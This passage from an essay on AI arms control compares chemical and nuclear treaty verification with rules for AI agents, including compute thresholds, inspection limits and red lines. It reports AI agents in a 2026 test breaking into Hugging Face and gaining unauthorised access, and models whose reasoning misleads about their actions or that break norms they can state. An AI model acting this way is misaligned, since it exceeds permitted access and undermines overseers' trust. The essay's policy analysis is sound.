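The treaty binds states, which have to pass laws to bind everyone else. Pakistan's law, which Derechos reproduces, turns the promises of Article I into a list of prohibitions that begins "No person shall".

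On July 7, 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile, which was also the last that any OPCW member had declared (OPCW, 2023). By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. This is a remarkable achievement, but it covers only declared weapons. The Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* notes that some states are believed to have secret reserves, and Syria certainly did.

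### Applying the ban to an AI agent

Each part of the chemical weapons ban targets something different, and AI agents complicate all of them. In most cases, governments could still write a similar rule for the people who build or run an agent.

| Part of the ban | What it acts on | Problem with an AI agent | Possible rule for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | The holder's purpose | The holder's purpose may be harmless | Match the agent's tools and access to its task |
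| Duty not to assist | Those who help a violator | An agent can help without its operator knowing | Test for such behavior before release |
| Schedules and declarations | Known chemicals at known sites | Nobody can list everything a model can do | Declare large training runs |
| Inspection | Material and equipment | Copying software leaves nothing missing | Inspect data centers and safeguards |
| Destruction | Stockpiles | A copy may survive | Supervise deletion before a model spreads |
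| Stigma | Leaders who fear disgrace | No leader chose the attack | Condemn careless release |

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show the problem with regulating AI by purpose. If a treaty had allowed powerful AI models only for permitted purposes, and in amounts suited to those purposes, OpenAI would have been complying while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, because it was using the models for research. Unlike sarin, which can leak from a research laboratory but can't make plans, AI agents can adopt a plan that their owner never had.

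Inspectors could try to judge the agent's purpose instead of the owner's, but they would have to infer it from the agent's behavior and written reasoning. Anthropic's reruns showed that such reasoning is a poor guide to what a model will do.

The second condition, that type and quantity must fit the purpose, transfers better to AI. An agent that books flights doesn't need password-cracking software, and an agent in a hacking test doesn't need the public internet. An inspector could check an agent's tools and network access without knowing what anyone intended. But OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, so the inspector would also have to test how well the barriers to further access held.

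The duty not to assist has a similar gap. If an agent persuaded a chemist to make a nerve agent, the chemist would be breaking the law. But the AI agent is not a "person" under a law like Pakistan's, and its operator might not have known about the conversation. Article I prohibits assistance "in any way" but doesn't say whether someone can assist a violation unknowingly. A new rule could avoid this question by making it an offense to release an agent without testing how it responds to such opportunities.

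Training AI models to refuse harmful acts is not fully equivalent to stigma. Training does help, as the better behavior of Anthropic's later models suggests, but in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 could state the norm when asked and still break it. Human leaders do this too, but they can lose allies or office when others find out.

### Computing power as the material to count

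Inspections work best when there is something to count. For AI, the usual candidate is computing power. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a large language model, like a nuclear bomb, requires physical inputs that few can obtain. Training one takes advanced chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose a treaty covers any training run of at least 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The smallest run under the treaty would need

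10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which is hard to hide.

Panda's objection in the Federation of American Scientists volume, that nobody can say how much computing is dangerous, applies to any such limit. The computing needed for a given ability also falls over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in two years as it is today. If better methods cut the computing needed to a sixth each year, after two years the same ability would take about 80,000 chip-days, or 800 chips for 100 days. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch more and more ordinary companies.

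Small errors in the records would then become a serious problem. A data center with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. If repairs, idle time and poor records leave 5 percent of this unexplained, the gap is 500,000 chip-days, which is too small to conceal a run of 2.9 million chip-days but large enough to conceal six runs of 80,000. The IAEA has a similar difficulty at large plutonium plants, but it can return and measure the plutonium again, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it computed last month.

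Panda also points out that private companies make, own and distribute most of the world's computing power, whereas states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs. And he sees no obvious bargain that the leaders in AI could offer everyone else for accepting a limit on computing. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament.

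Counting chips may reveal that someone is training a powerful model, but running the finished model as an agent takes far fewer chips. If thieves copied the model, an inspector would still find every chip in place and every hour of computing accounted for, so these checks would not reveal the theft.

### Telling civilian from military use

Almost every weapon has a civilian relative, and yet states have managed to limit many of them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the differences with two questions. How easily can an outsider tell military from civilian use? And how widely do the armed forces and the economy use the technology? If the uses look alike, inspectors need to come closer. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors who come close will see a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, including these:

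| | Uses are easy to tell apart | Uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear material: agreement possible with close inspection |
| Many uses | Warships: agreement possible with distant or limited inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: a "dead zone" where agreement almost always fails |

Chemical weapons inspections exposed few military secrets because only specialized units of the armed forces handled the weapons. But chemistry is important to much of the economy, and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

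Vaynman and Volpe illustrate the dead zone with anti-satellite weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that compliance with a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much. The two countries did reach agreements on missiles in the same period.

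Klyman and Piliero see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in nuclear technology and none in AI. Vaynman and Volpe seem to disagree about nuclear technology, citing American officials who worried in the 1950s that the same plants could serve both purposes. Both are partly right. A power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, but an inspector has to enter the enrichment plant to find out how far the uranium has been enriched. With AI, even an inspector with inside access might not find a comparable line, since the same model can help design a medicine or a poison.

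Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and states will refuse to let rivals study software that they use everywhere. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of which systems they possess. They admit that under such rules, other states could respond only after the damage was done.

Their framework is persuasive for AI that a government deliberately turns into a weapon, but it is less useful for AI agents that choose their own targets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were civilian software in a civilian test, so even an inspector who could perfectly distinguish military from civilian AI would have approved them. A rule about behavior must also specify whose behavior it governs. If that has to be the operator's, the rule must cover acts that cause no harm by themselves, such as leaving an agent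 connected to the internet, which are much harder to detect from abroad than an attack.

### When better verification exposes more

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the tests that required inspections.

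Daley uses the episode to consider a possible agreement on AI between the United States and China. Each side would declare any training run above a certain size before it began. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint office would compare these records with inventories of chips and could ask to visit a site when something looked wrong. Daley thinks this agreement has a better chance than a cap on AI because it would only prevent surprises, except with a state that expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead in secret.

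His main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose inspectors receive detailed records of a data center's power use. They can confirm that a declared run took place, but they might also work out how efficient the rival's methods are and when its next model will be ready. With better AI to analyze the records, inspectors would find more violations and more secrets. If the rival then gives them less detail, some doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand closer inspection.

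Engineers may be able to ease the problem. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how they were used without revealing the training method. This would be better than anything the negotiators of 1963 had, but each side would have to trust chips that a rival might have made or tampered with.

Daley's agreement covers training, but OpenAI's July intrusion happened while the company was testing models. Even if both sides had truthfully declared every training run, the agents would still have reached Hugging Face. The records would be useful against such accidents only if they also covered testing and everyday use, which would reveal even more about a company's business.

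### Red lines for AI

Because limits on capability are so hard to verify, many proposals focus on prohibiting a few acts, often called red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed several. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

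The Beijing proposals are unusual because they describe what the AI system does, while the Chemical Weapons Convention lists things that people must not do. A red line against autonomous attacks would apply even if nobody ordered the attack, a case the chemical ban doesn't cover. But software can't sign a treaty, so governments would still have to decide which person or company is responsible for a violation and how to prove it.

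Klyman and Piliero would start with how states behave. They recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval maneuvers without limiting the ships themselves. An AI version might require states to warn one another about dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Klyman and Piliero also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would close much the same legal gap as a treaty modeled on the Space Liability Convention. Their other example, the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking, is less encouraging because American officials later accused China of breaking it.

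Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable favored narrower limits, above all one against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They did not believe that anyone could create a ready-made equivalent of the nuclear inspection system, and preferred to start with voluntary commitments, shared testing methods and regular meetings of experts. Dumbacher (2025) draws a similar conclusion from history in *The Path of Most Resistance*. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can see. States have accepted binding treaties for some technologies that cause physical destruction, but at most informal arrangements for information technologies. For chemical weapons, too, a norm came first and controls came later, though 72 years passed between the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

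In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper from late November, Dasdan (2026) still calls international coordination on AI "nascent and non-binding". He compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds conditions less favorable for AI on most of them. The comparison is his own qualitative assessment, and it assumes that each developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. A disaster that hurt all of them could change that incentive.

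The OPCW has also begun to study AI. It held a conference on the subject in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a working group. AI could help chemists design new poisons, but it could also help inspectors notice suspicious patterns in trade. Dumbacher adds the risk that an adversary could use advanced AI to alter the data in an investigation of a chemical attack. The OPCW's case against Syria over Ltamenah rested partly on bomb parts that specialists struggled to open, and such parts would be much harder to fake than a video or a flight log.
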